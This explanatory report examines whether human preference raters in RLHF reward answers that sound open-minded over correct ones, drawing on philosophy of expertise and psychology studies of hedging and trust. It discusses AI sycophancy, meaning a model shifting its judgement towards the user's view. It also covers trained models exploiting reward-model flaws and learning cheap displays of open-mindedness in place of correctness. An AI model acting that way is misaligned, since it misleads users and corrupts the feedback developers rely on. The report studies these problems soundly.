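# Whether human preference raters reward apparent open-mindedness over correctness

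## What does it mean to reward apparent open-mindedness over correctness?

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on human judgements of which answer is better. The people who make these judgements, called preference raters, read a question and two or more answers written by a language model, then mark the answer they prefer. Some are contractors who follow written instructions, and others are ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. Many of the questions are about things the rater doesn't know, and checking an answer properly can take far longer than choosing one. Raters still choose, and anyone can see whether an answer says "probably", sets out both sides of a dispute, or begins by granting that the questioner has a point.

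Preference raters reward apparent open-mindedness over correctness if they give more credit to answers for sounding open-minded than for being correct. An answer can sound open-minded whether or not the speaker is. If raters do reward this, training on their ratings could produce models that sound open-minded without being right any more often. Philosophers disagree about whether real open-mindedness is a good mark of an expert, but that is a separate question.

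### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such ratings to change how a model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher.

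Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt; ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second language model that gives any answer to a prompt a single score. In the last step, the main model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The team added a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model, to limit how far the main model could exploit flaws in the scoring.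 In this step the reward model replaces the human raters, with whatever habits their choices contained.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the answer the rater chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score would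 not change the probabilities, and no point on the scale stands for "correct".

Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. A rater who faces two wrong answers still produces a usable comparison. Raters also disagree a fair amount. The contractors whose rankings trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Developers also choose what raters should value. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Textbook warnings usually concern confident answers rather than hedged ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

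RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, developers also train on verified correctness, so raters' tastes matter much less. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, but the raters' habits still affect it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this method, called direct preference optimisation, from the same formula. Many teams replace human comparisons with judgements by AI models, and according to Lambert, the balance between the two in the newest models is unknown. Human raters therefore probably have the most influence on questions that no program can check, though it is hard to tell from outside exactly how much.

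### Four displays

"Open-mindedness" can refer to several traits of an answer. Suppose a user falsely claims that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon and asks for confirmation. The wordings below are invented.

| Display | What the reader sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Words that weaken the claim | "Probably not, though I am not certain." |
| Several viewpoints | More than one position, side by side | "Some people say that it is visible, while others say it is too narrow." |
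| Receptiveness | Willingness to engage with the other person's view | "I can see why you would think so, given its length. It is not visible, though." |
| Independence from authorities | Judgement that does not lean on experts or official sources | "Plenty of books repeat this, but the wall is too narrow to make out." |
| Independence from the user | Judgement that does not follow the user's opinion | "I disagree with you. It is not visible." |

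Independence has two rows because its two forms can conflict. An answer can contradict experts because it was written to agree with the user.

Hedging is the display of open-mindedness most closely tied to correctness. A speaker is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, and a calibrated "probably" gives the listener information. Hedging is misplaced in an answer about the Great Wall, but a forecast of next month's exchange rate is better hedged than stated flatly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people perceive answers without any markers of uncertainty as confident, so an experiment comparing hedged with plain answers compares two levels of apparent confidence, not hedging with a neutral baseline. The value of balance also depends on the question. Setting out several viewpoints is close to being the correct answer where informed people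 disagree, but it misleads where they don't.

A model can be receptive to a user's view without giving in to it, though the two are easy to confuse. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. An independent reply can be receptive, granting that the poem has some appeal but saying it has serious flaws, or dismissive, saying that the poem is bad and the user is wrong to like it. Praising the poem because the user likes it is sycophancy, whether the wording is warm or curt, because the model has shifted its answer towards what the user wants to hear.

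Making a model seem more open-minded can also change its judgements. Isley and colleagues measured whether models judged a moral conflict differently when it was presented in the user's own voice rather than in a neutral third-person version. On their scale, 0.5 means no difference and higher values mean siding with the user. Instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When they had the model settle its judgement first and then revise the wording, it scored 0.48 and still became much more receptive.

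Receptive language also overlaps with hedging, since social psychologists count hedges among its features, along with acknowledging the other view and stressing points of agreement. A preference for receptive answers is therefore poor evidence of a preference for hedges. The distinction matters because raters appear to score answers lower for admitting uncertainty and higher for disagreeing receptively.

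### Judging a quality that the rater cannot see

A rater who cannot check an answer has to infer its correctness from something visible. Psychologists describe this situation with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge estimates a hidden property from cues alone. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts the property, and cue use is how much the cue sways the judge. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applied both measures to nurses, defining the validity of a piece of clinical information as its correlation with the patient's actual state and its use as its correlation with the nurse's judgement. A cue can score high on one measure and near zero on the other.

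Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the formal version. They model the truth as a weighted sum of the cues, and the judgement as another weighted sum of the same cues. Accuracy is then the correlation between judgement and truth. If whatever the cues fail to explain on one side is unrelated to what they fail to explain on the other, accuracy comes to a product of three numbers:

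accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Here G is how closely the predictions from the judge's weights match those from the true weights, Re is how well the cues predict the truth, and Rs is how consistently the judge applies the weights. Across 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, mean accuracy was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79 and Rs at 0.80. These figures are respectable, but the cues in those tasks were, on average, quite informative. A language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. If the rater can see nothing that separates them, Re is close to zero, and rating more carefully does not improve accuracy.

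Bad ratings can have different causes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) lists them in general terms: a judge may lack valid cues, ignore them, or use them the wrong way. These causes need different remedies, since better instructions cannot help a rater who has no valid cues.

Length is a fairly clear example of a cue that people rely on more than they should when judging whether an answer is correct. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, report that longer explanations raised users' confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, similarly find that participants perceived longer answers as more factual in PRISM, a public collection of ratings in which people scored several models' answers to the same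 prompt. That result is a correlation between length and people's impressions. The analysis did not independently check which answers were true, so it doesn't show how far those impressions were justified.

The same gap will turn up in much of the evidence about open-mindedness. Evidence that raters like displays of open-mindedness is not enough to call the preference a mistake. We also need to know how well those displays track correctness, because a rater who cannot check an answer would do well to prefer hedged answers if they were more often right.

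### Three claims and an invented rater

"Rewarding open-mindedness over correctness" runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The ratings claim: a display raises an answer's ratings when correctness is equal.
- The reversal claim: a display can make a wrong answer beat a right one.
- The training claim: training on such ratings increases the display without increasing correctness.

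To test the ratings claim, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in manner but agree in substance. Isley and colleagues built such pairs from replies to people who had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. Each of 200 participants read five cases, each with an original reply and a more receptive rewrite that kept the verdict against the asker. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewrites of human-written replies an average of 1.50 points higher than the originals. The difference was 0.13 points for model-written replies, which were more receptive to begin with. These results support the ratings claim for receptiveness in moral advice, but they don't test the reversal claim, because both replies in a pair gave the same verdict. Testing that claim requires questions with known answers and pairs in which the wrong answer appears more open-minded. Testing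 the training claim requires comparing models before and after training.

Suppose a rater gives an answer 1.0 for being correct and 0.4 for displaying open-mindedness, and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The rater compares a correct answer that doesn't display open-mindedness with a wrong one that does.

If the rater can see which answer is correct, the correct one leads by 0.6 and wins with probability 0.65. If not, correctness doesn't affect the rater's impression, so the wrong answer leads by 0.4 and the correct one wins with probability 0.40. If the rater can tell only 20% of the time, the correct answer wins 45% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.40). This rater cares two and a half times as much about correctness as about the display of open-mindedness, but on hard questions the display still makes the wrong answer win more often. The rater would have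 to be able to tell about 40% of the time for the correct answer to have an even chance.

A developer who fits a reward model has only the rater's choices to work from, and those choices reverse the rater's actual priorities. When two answers have the same tone but only one is right, this rater picks the right one just 55% of the time. When two answers are equally correct but only one displays open-mindedness, the rater picks that one 60% of the time. Under the formula, these rates imply a score gap of 0.19 for correctness and 0.40 for the display of open-mindedness, so the reward model would value the display about twice as highly as correctness.

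Even if raters reward apparent open-mindedness over correctness, training on their ratings does not necessarily teach a model to prioritize it. Raters still reward correct answers to some extent, so training pushes towards both. But adding "I can see why you would think so" takes a few words, while getting a hard question right may be beyond the model, so the model will probably learn the easier behavior first. InstructGPT did sometimes give long hedging answers to simple questions, but that alone does not establish why.

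Training can also change how well the display predicts correctness. Suppose that before training, in pairs where only one answer has the display, that answer is the correct one 70% of the time. A rater who cannot check anything and leans towards the display with the same weight of 0.4 then picks the correct answer 54% of the time. Once a trained model puts the display on every answer, right or wrong, that rate falls to 50%.

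## Is open-mindedness a good sign of expertise?

A lay judge is anyone who must decide whom or what to believe on a subject in which they have no expertise. Examples include a preference rater with a hard question and a patient whose two doctors disagree. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about how lay judges should decide, including whether they should favour the speaker who seems more open-minded. This is, in effect, a debate about the cue validity of seeming open-minded.

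### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) took up a question from Plato's *Charmides* about whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's version concerns a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. A scientist assessing a colleague can at least compare the colleague's claims with her own views, but the novice has no views on the subject, or none that he trusts enough to settle the dispute.

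Goldman defines an expert in a field as someone who has many true beliefs about it and the skill to use them to answer new questions. Reputation doesn't count, so a celebrated professor who is mostly wrong is not an expert in this sense, and neither is someone slightly less misinformed than a badly misinformed public. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which a person who knows the evidence and the literature thoroughly is an expert even if their own conclusions are false. Lay judges have trouble telling the two kinds of expert apart because they can sound exactly alike.

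Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use, starting with the experts' arguments. Much of what an expert argues rests on statements that only other experts can check, and the novice usually can't tell how strongly those statements support the conclusion. But the novice can still follow the dispute, and if one expert offers a rebuttal to every point while the other never does, Goldman takes this "dialectical superiority" as some sign of greater knowledge. He puts much less weight on speed and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

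Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, thinks even this is too generous. When a scientist debates a flat-Earther, the flat-Earther can prepare a plausible answer to each of the well-known grounds for believing that the Earth is round, because there are only so many. The scientist can't prepare in the same way, because there is no limit to the number of bad arguments for a flat Earth, and she may hear some of them for the first time on stage. The flat-Earther may well do better in the debate as a result.

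The other four kinds of evidence have weaknesses of their own, which Goldman and Harris set out between them:

- Agreement from other experts adds little if they all copy the same source. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is false.
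- Credentials record the approval of other experts, but phony institutions hand them out too, and outsiders struggle to tell which institutions are real.
- Interests and biases are fairly easy to grasp. Anyone can see why a person with ties to the fossil fuel industry might deny climate change. Conspiracy theorists turn the same reasoning around and claim that mainstream experts have a financial motive to agree.
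- Track records work well for weather forecasters, whose predictions anyone can check within days. Historians make few predictions, and climate scientists make complex ones that may take decades to test.

A preference rater often lacks most of this evidence. Unsigned answers don't show the writer's credentials, interests or past predictions, and looking up what experts think takes time. The rater is left with the arguments and how the answers present them.

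### Matheson's addition

Harris discusses two further signs of expertise that the philosopher David Matheson suggested in 2005. One is how well a speaker fits separate pieces of evidence into a coherent whole. Harris doubts its value because conspiracy theorists are good at connecting unrelated facts, such as the apparent flutter of the American flag in a photograph from the airless Moon.

Matheson's other sign of expertise is whether the speaker takes opposing views and inconvenient evidence seriously and admits past mistakes. Matheson called this moral superiority, but Harris treats it as superiority in intellectual virtue because it amounts to open-mindedness and humility.

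Open-mindedness seems at first to be a good sign of expertise. People who won't consider alternatives are unlikely to discover their mistakes, and people who won't admit mistakes will have trouble learning from them. Open-minded and humble people should therefore become more reliable over time. Lay judges also seem able to spot these qualities, or at least their absence. For example, someone with no training in chemistry can notice when a chemist dismisses every objection.

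### Harris's argument that the displays mislead

Harris replies that lay judges see displays of open-mindedness rather than open-mindedness itself, and that the displays are a poor guide to who knows what. His argument needs roughly five premises:

1. Lay judges use displays of open-mindedness and independence to decide whom to trust.
2. The displays are easy to fake, and unreliable speakers often stage them.
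3. Real experts often fail to put on the same displays, and sometimes look closed-minded.
4. Experts who merely imitated the displays would be insincere and would do little good.
5. Experts who really became more open-minded and independent, as the public understands those words, would become less reliable.

If the first three are true, people who follow the displays will often trust the wrong speakers. The last two are meant to rule out the obvious remedy of experts putting on better displays themselves. All five are at least partly empirical, and Harris supports them mainly with examples.

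He considers it plausible that lay people use such displays, but he doesn't test this. Experiments on lay trust provide more direct evidence than his examples do.

To support the claim that unreliable speakers put on displays of open-mindedness, he points to promoters of conspiracy theories. They refuse to take official accounts for granted, challenge defenders of the accepted view to debates and urge their followers to think for themselves. Urging this makes them seem to have no agenda, but they often also offer misleading evidence for a conclusion they have already chosen. Young-Earth creationists also challenge biologists to debates, and promoters of alternative medicine complain that nobody gives them a fair hearing.

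Harris cites two studies as evidence that the displays of open-mindedness may not be genuine. Swami and colleagues (2014) found that more open-minded people were less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Altay and colleagues (2023) found that conspiracy theorists use other people's judgements as evidence in much the same way as everyone else. Harris calls the evidence on open-mindedness far from conclusive. His argument is also mostly about people who promote conspiracy theories, and a finding about people who believe the theories may not apply to those who promote them.

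Experts can look closed-minded in familiar ways. Biologists often refuse to debate creationists and advise others to refuse too. Scientists rely on results they haven't checked, and many tell the public to "trust the science". A public challenge to debate therefore helps the challenger, who looks open-minded while a scientist who declines looks as if she has something to hide.

Experts could also make a show of open-mindedness by releasing their data without interpreting it and encouraging people to do their own research. The public might then trust them more but would learn less from them, because most people need an expert to interpret the data. Harris considers the insincerity a further drawback, though philosophers disagree about how far sincerity matters here. John (2018) argued that sincerity, transparency and honesty are not necessarily virtues in expert institutions, and *Science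 Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) defends them against his argument.

Experts might instead become more open-minded in practice. A scientist who refused to rely on her colleagues would spend her career repeating their work. In Harris's view, doctors who debated and tested every alternative treatment for COVID-19 would have wasted much of their time, and some people who give discredited ideas an equal hearing end up believing them. He adds that a field can benefit from stubborn members, because together they explore a range of reasonable ideas more thoroughly than accommodating people would. His position is more radical than that of some other critics of open-mindedness. Cabral writes in *Open-Mindedness and Epistemic Dependence* that philosophers who tell lay people to defer rather than inquire still tend to think that scientists need intellectual virtues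 to advance their fields.

The dilemma also leaves out a less demanding option. An expert can grant that a question is reasonable, say which parts of her answer are uncertain, and explain why she won't debate the matter on stage. She can do all this sincerely and without reopening questions that she has good reason to consider settled. Harris's examples mostly concern debates, equal hearings and doing without colleagues, all of which take far more of an expert's time than a change of wording. The rewritten replies that Isley and colleagues tested were more receptive but kept the same verdict, so at least one display of open-mindedness can improve without any loss of accuracy.

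### Which virtues people advertise

Harris borrows the term "intellectual virtue signalling" from Levy's *Intellectual Virtue Signalling* (2023), where it means advertising one's supposed intellectual virtues to gain status. Levy's main example is the "instant expert" on social media who had never mentioned Ukraine before the Russian invasion but was soon posting long threads about Putin's real motives.

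Levy sees some value in such threads. The people who write them are typically intelligent, may have read a good deal, and sometimes contribute an original idea. A complex argument is also a fairly credible signal of intelligence, just as a gazelle's high leaps in front of a predator are a signal of fitness. But an intelligent person may know little about Ukraine, and some of the attention that instant experts win would otherwise go to people who have studied the country for years.

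Levy infers which virtues people will advertise from what attracts attention, such as quickness and intelligence. Intellectual autonomy and courage also attract attention, because a contrarian offers something readers can't easily find elsewhere, while anyone can repeat the mainstream view. Humility rarely does, since it is hard to display and may direct attention to the people the speaker defers to. Levy also notes that most instant experts sound certain.

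This fits awkwardly with Harris's extension of the idea to open-mindedness. Levy's instant expert displays independence from authorities but seldom hedges. Levy gives a reason to distrust such displays. Social media rewards people for contradicting experts, and somebody who contradicts experts on one subject after another is probably wrong more often than the experts are. There is no comparable reason to distrust somebody who says "I am not sure". If pretenders seldom say it, hedging might even be a mildly good sign of expertise.

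Levy suggests spotting virtue signalling by checking whether a speaker has a history of commenting quickly and at length on many unrelated subjects, without relevant expertise and usually against the mainstream. Most of this test is useless to a preference rater, because a chatbot answers quickly and at length on every subject, whether its answer is right or wrong.

Whether a signal of epistemic virtue works depends on its audience. Saint-Croix, in *Epistemic Virtue Signaling and the Double Bind of Testimonial Injustice*, defines such signalling by the norms of the group whose good opinion the speaker wants, and what those norms count as virtues may not be real ones. A "Vaccines work!" badge can raise its wearer's standing among people who respect the scientific consensus and lower it among people who think that respect is gullible.

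Saint-Croix describes a tactic that comes close to faking Matheson's sign directly. A speaker says that he used to be a sceptic, then describes the paranormal experience that changed his mind. Admitting that he was wrong makes him seem responsive to evidence. Saint-Croix cites Stone (2014), which found the tactic successful.

According to Saint-Croix, though, people who notice that a speaker is trying to impress them tend to think less of him. She cites Oppenheimer (2006), who found that needlessly complicated language made writers seem less intelligent. Some signals are also honest and useful. For example, a customer who uses the right jargon in a hardware shop saves the assistant from explaining the basics. Saint-Croix's examples make it hard to generalize about whether displays mislead, because that depends on how the audience reads them and how well the speaker knows the audience.

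### Unreliable, or a sign of the opposite?

Harris concludes that displays of intellectual virtue are not reliably correlated with expertise and may be negatively correlated with it. A lay judge should ignore these displays if they are unrelated to expertise, but count them against the speaker if the correlation is negative.

Suppose a lay judge thinks a speaker is equally likely to be an expert or a pretender, and the speaker then offers to debate anyone. How much the judge can learn from the offer depends on how often experts and pretenders each make one.

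| Experts who offer to debate | Pretenders who offer to debate | Chance that a speaker who offers is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |

When the offer is easy to fake, pretenders can make it about as often as experts do, as in the second row. But the offer is a bad sign only if experts make it less often than pretenders. Harris gives examples of experts who refuse debates but doesn't estimate how common refusals are compared with offers.

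Harris's examples also come mostly from subjects such as evolution and the shape of the Earth, on which experts nearly all agree and have the most reason to refuse a debate. Goldman's novice may instead face two credentialed scientists who disagree about an open question, and Harris gives no reason to think that the less knowledgeable one will seem more open-minded.

The negative correlation between apparent open-mindedness and expertise is therefore most plausible for a few displays, mainly offers to debate and independence from authorities, on questions that experts consider settled. The argument applies much less to hedging, or to admitting a mistake when the admission damages the speaker's reputation. Unlike the story of the converted sceptic, such an admission doesn't make the speaker's current claim more persuasive.

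Harris's examples also compare different kinds of people. Conspiracy promoters have a motive to look open-minded, while scientists are busy with other work. There is no such difference in motive when a rater compares two answers from the same language model. Apparent open-mindedness is still easy to fake, but whether it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones depends on the model's training, and the behaviour of creationists is not evidence about that.

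### Open only to plausible alternatives

Much of Harris's case assumes that an open-minded person takes any alternative seriously. Many philosophers require less. Cabral defines an open-minded person as someone who is willing and, within limits, able to understand and evaluate the merits of "worthwhile" standpoints other than her own. By this definition, an established scholar can ignore emails from strangers who claim to have made great discoveries, and a biologist can decline to debate a creationist, without being closed-minded. If lay judges looked for this quality, they would have no reason to rate the biologist lower, and Matheson's advice might work after all.

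Harris takes no side on whether the refined definition is better. He replies that there is little reason to expect the public to hold it, and that people will trust whoever seems virtuous by their own standards. This is another empirical premise, and he gives no survey evidence for it. It is plausible, but it leaves open how crude the public's idea of open-mindedness is. Many people, for example, would presumably not blame an astronomer for declining to debate a flat-Earther.

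Even a lay judge who held the refined notion would have trouble applying it. He would have to know whether the alternative an expert ignored was worthwhile, and he may have needed an expert to tell him that. If a doctor refuses to discuss an unfamiliar treatment, her patient can't tell from the refusal whether she is closed-minded or has good reason to dismiss it. He could ask what other doctors think of the treatment, but then he is relying on agreement among experts, and her open-mindedness adds little. Cabral quotes a similar remark by Levy, that it is extremely difficult to judge reliably when a situation calls for open-mindedness. Going beyond Harris's reply, I think this difficulty would remain even if everyone took a course in philosophy.

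Peters, Turner and Battaly distinguish humility from open-mindedness in a way that may help experts more than lay judges. They argue that when we face an extremist view we know to be false, we should be humble but not open-minded. We should own our intellectual limitations but still be unwilling to revise our belief that the view is false. An expert who followed this advice could admit what she doesn't know while refusing to debate the view. A lay judge who followed Matheson's advice would then have to decide whether to count her admission or her refusal.

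Direct replies to Harris are hard to find, but Cabral answers a related argument against open-mindedness in listeners. The argument is that someone with a true belief who seriously considers the opposite may talk himself out of it, so lay people do better to defer dogmatically to experts. Cabral replies that a dogmatic listener never corrects his false beliefs, and that dogmatic deference only helps if he has picked the right authority. Lay people who defer therefore still need a way to choose between experts, which is the problem Goldman raised.

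Harris draws two possible conclusions. The pessimistic one is that displays of intellectual virtue are at best useless for finding experts. Lay people would then do better to learn how science can succeed despite individual scientists' failings, so that they can trust a consensus without having to admire the people behind it. The optimistic one is that people can learn a more sophisticated understanding of these virtues, much as most of us have learned that a used-car salesman's friendliness is weak evidence of his character.

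He thinks the two are partly compatible, and recommends cautiously trusting people who show real intellectual virtue while relying on scientific institutions to keep their failings in check. A preference rater can't easily rely on those institutions, because an unsigned answer has no scientific community behind it unless it cites work that the rater has the time and skill to check.

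## Do lay people trust experts who hedge, admit limits or think for themselves?

Harris's case against displays of open-mindedness assumes that lay people use them to decide whom to trust. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption, mostly by studying hedging. In their experiments, people think less of an adviser who says "I am not sure", but they hardly mind one who gives a range or a probability, and they sometimes follow such advice more readily. Speakers who turn out to be wrong lose more credibility if they were confident than if they were hesitant.

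Several of these studies report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme ones. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

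The advisers' confidence also affected how much the students thought each adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls they thought each had made. Price and Stone explain this with a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This is reasonable when confidence is a sign of knowledge, as it often is, since people who know a fact tend to state it flatly. But people who rely on the heuristic give the same credit to unfounded confidence.

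Experience may not correct the preference for confident advisers. Suppose ten stocks each have a 70% chance of rising, and seven of them rise. A calibrated adviser says 70% every time, while an overconfident one says 95%. The overconfident adviser is closer on the seven stocks that rise, so a client who compares the forecasts one at a time will favour him seven times out of ten. But he is much further off on the other three. Few clients average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall), but on that measure the calibrated adviser scores 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.27, where lower is better.

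Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers, who tend to question their first impressions, saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that students with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy thinking hard, were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The findings could both be right, since these may be different traits, but it is hard to tell from them whether choosing more thoughtful raters would reduce the appeal of confidence.

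### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Hedging can express doubt about oneself or uncertainty about the facts. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. The invented wordings below show how an adviser's confidence can vary independently of the certainty of the advice.

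| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | "The home team will win." | "The home team has a 60% chance of winning." |
| Unsure adviser | "I am not sure, but I think the home team will win." | "I am not sure, but I'd give the home team a 60% chance." |

Participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who were "not sure". They did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or called one event "more likely" than another. In two of the studies, participants chose between advisers and were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers gain from sounding confident but not from pretending that the future is certain.

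The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser qualified the advice with "probably". This matters because "probably" is one of the most typical hedges. Participants may have disliked it because it weakens the advice without indicating by how much, whereas a listener learns something from "60%" or "between 30 and 60 points".

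Lohre (2020) suggested in a conference poster that people may accept uncertainty more readily when a decision-maker attributes it to chance or outside causes than when it comes from the decision-maker's own lack of knowledge. Rude (2023) proposed in a talk that the kind of uncertainty people perceive might explain why some researchers find that overprecise forecasts make experts more credible, while others find that ranges do no harm.

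If this is right, how much people penalize an honest hedge depends on the question. Nobody can know next month's exchange rate, so a speaker who gives a range does no worse than an ideal expert would. But somebody could look up the date of a medieval battle, so a speaker who is unsure of it can only be admitting ignorance, which people would penalize more. Preference raters judge many answers to questions of this second type.

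### Liking an adviser and following the advice

People may rate an adviser well without following the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, therefore measured whether people followed advice when money depended on being right. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants in total. Ten were about sports, one was about COVID-19 deaths and one was about other people's preferences.

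In a typical study, participants predicted how many points two American football teams would score between them. They then saw advice that gave a best guess, such as 45 points. For some participants, the advice also included a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Everyone chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advised best guess, and earned a small bonus if the number they submitted was close.

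In the sports studies, the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. The effect ran in this direction in nine of the ten studies and was statistically significant in five. One study measured how far people moved towards the advice, using a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction)

Someone who first predicts 40, sees advice of 50 and settles on 43 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The interval raised this weight by 0.03 to 0.04, so a person who started ten points from the advice would move less than half a point closer to it. The effect is small, but it runs against the common belief that admitting uncertainty makes advice less persuasive.

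Only two of the 12 studies presented the advice as coming from a person. In the others, it came from a statistical model, and people may expect intervals from a model. So the studies provide less evidence about human advisers than the number of participants suggests.

The most troubling result is that an interval can make bad advice more persuasive, as well as good advice. In one baseball study, some participants received good forecasts of the number of hits, while others received the same forecasts after the researchers had shifted each one up or down by a random 5 to 8 hits, which made them worse than the participants' own guesses. All participants had seen how the model performed on earlier games, yet the effect of the interval did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad. Among the experiments on hedging, this one comes closest to testing whether manner outweighs correctness,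 though it didn't compare a wrong answer with an interval to a right answer without one.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why intervals might persuade. People who understand that the world is uncertain may not believe an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen. Or people may check their own guess against the interval and defer to the adviser if the guess falls outside it. If the second reason is right, the interval persuades because it contains information about the game, and it need not make the adviser seem more open-minded.

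### Trust in the claim and trust in its source

Uncertainty can lower belief in a claim without lowering trust in the person who made it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) measured both. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. A control group read only an estimate, which in the unemployment text was 1,484,000 people. A second group also read a range, in this case from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants rated the number and the writers of the report on seven-point scales.

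| | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or trust in the writers. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by one point (d = 0.75) and trust in the writers by about a third of a point (d = 0.28).

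Readers who learn that a figure may be off can reasonably rely on it less, since an uncertain estimate is less informative, as van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge. They have much less reason to think worse of the people who honestly reported the uncertainty. A preference rater usually records a single choice between answers, which mixes judgements of the claim with judgements of its source. An admission of uncertainty that rightly lowers belief in a claim may therefore lower the answer's rating, even though it made the answer more honest.

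People also seem to notice a caveat more than its size. In a second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". None of this significantly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. People trusted the milder versions slightly more than the original wording, but not significantly more than the strongest versions. If raters react the same way, a model that is slightly unsure and one that is mostly guessing might be marked down by a similar amount for admitting it, so the ratings would give a developer little help in teaching calibration.

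In a third experiment, which used eight versions of a news article on unemployment, readers who saw the hedged figure "an estimated 116,000" perceived no more uncertainty than readers who saw "116,000". Compared with the version that mentioned no uncertainty, some versions lowered trust in the figures, but none significantly lowered trust in the civil servants responsible for them.

These topics may be too dull to provoke distrust, so the researchers then surveyed a national sample of about 1,050 people about migration from the European Union, on which British opinion is divided. Again, an explicit statement that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust in the number (d = 0.42), but the ranges did not. No version reduced trust in the civil servants. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the caveats much as everyone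 else did.

van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four experiments:

| Form of uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number (d) | Effect on trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |

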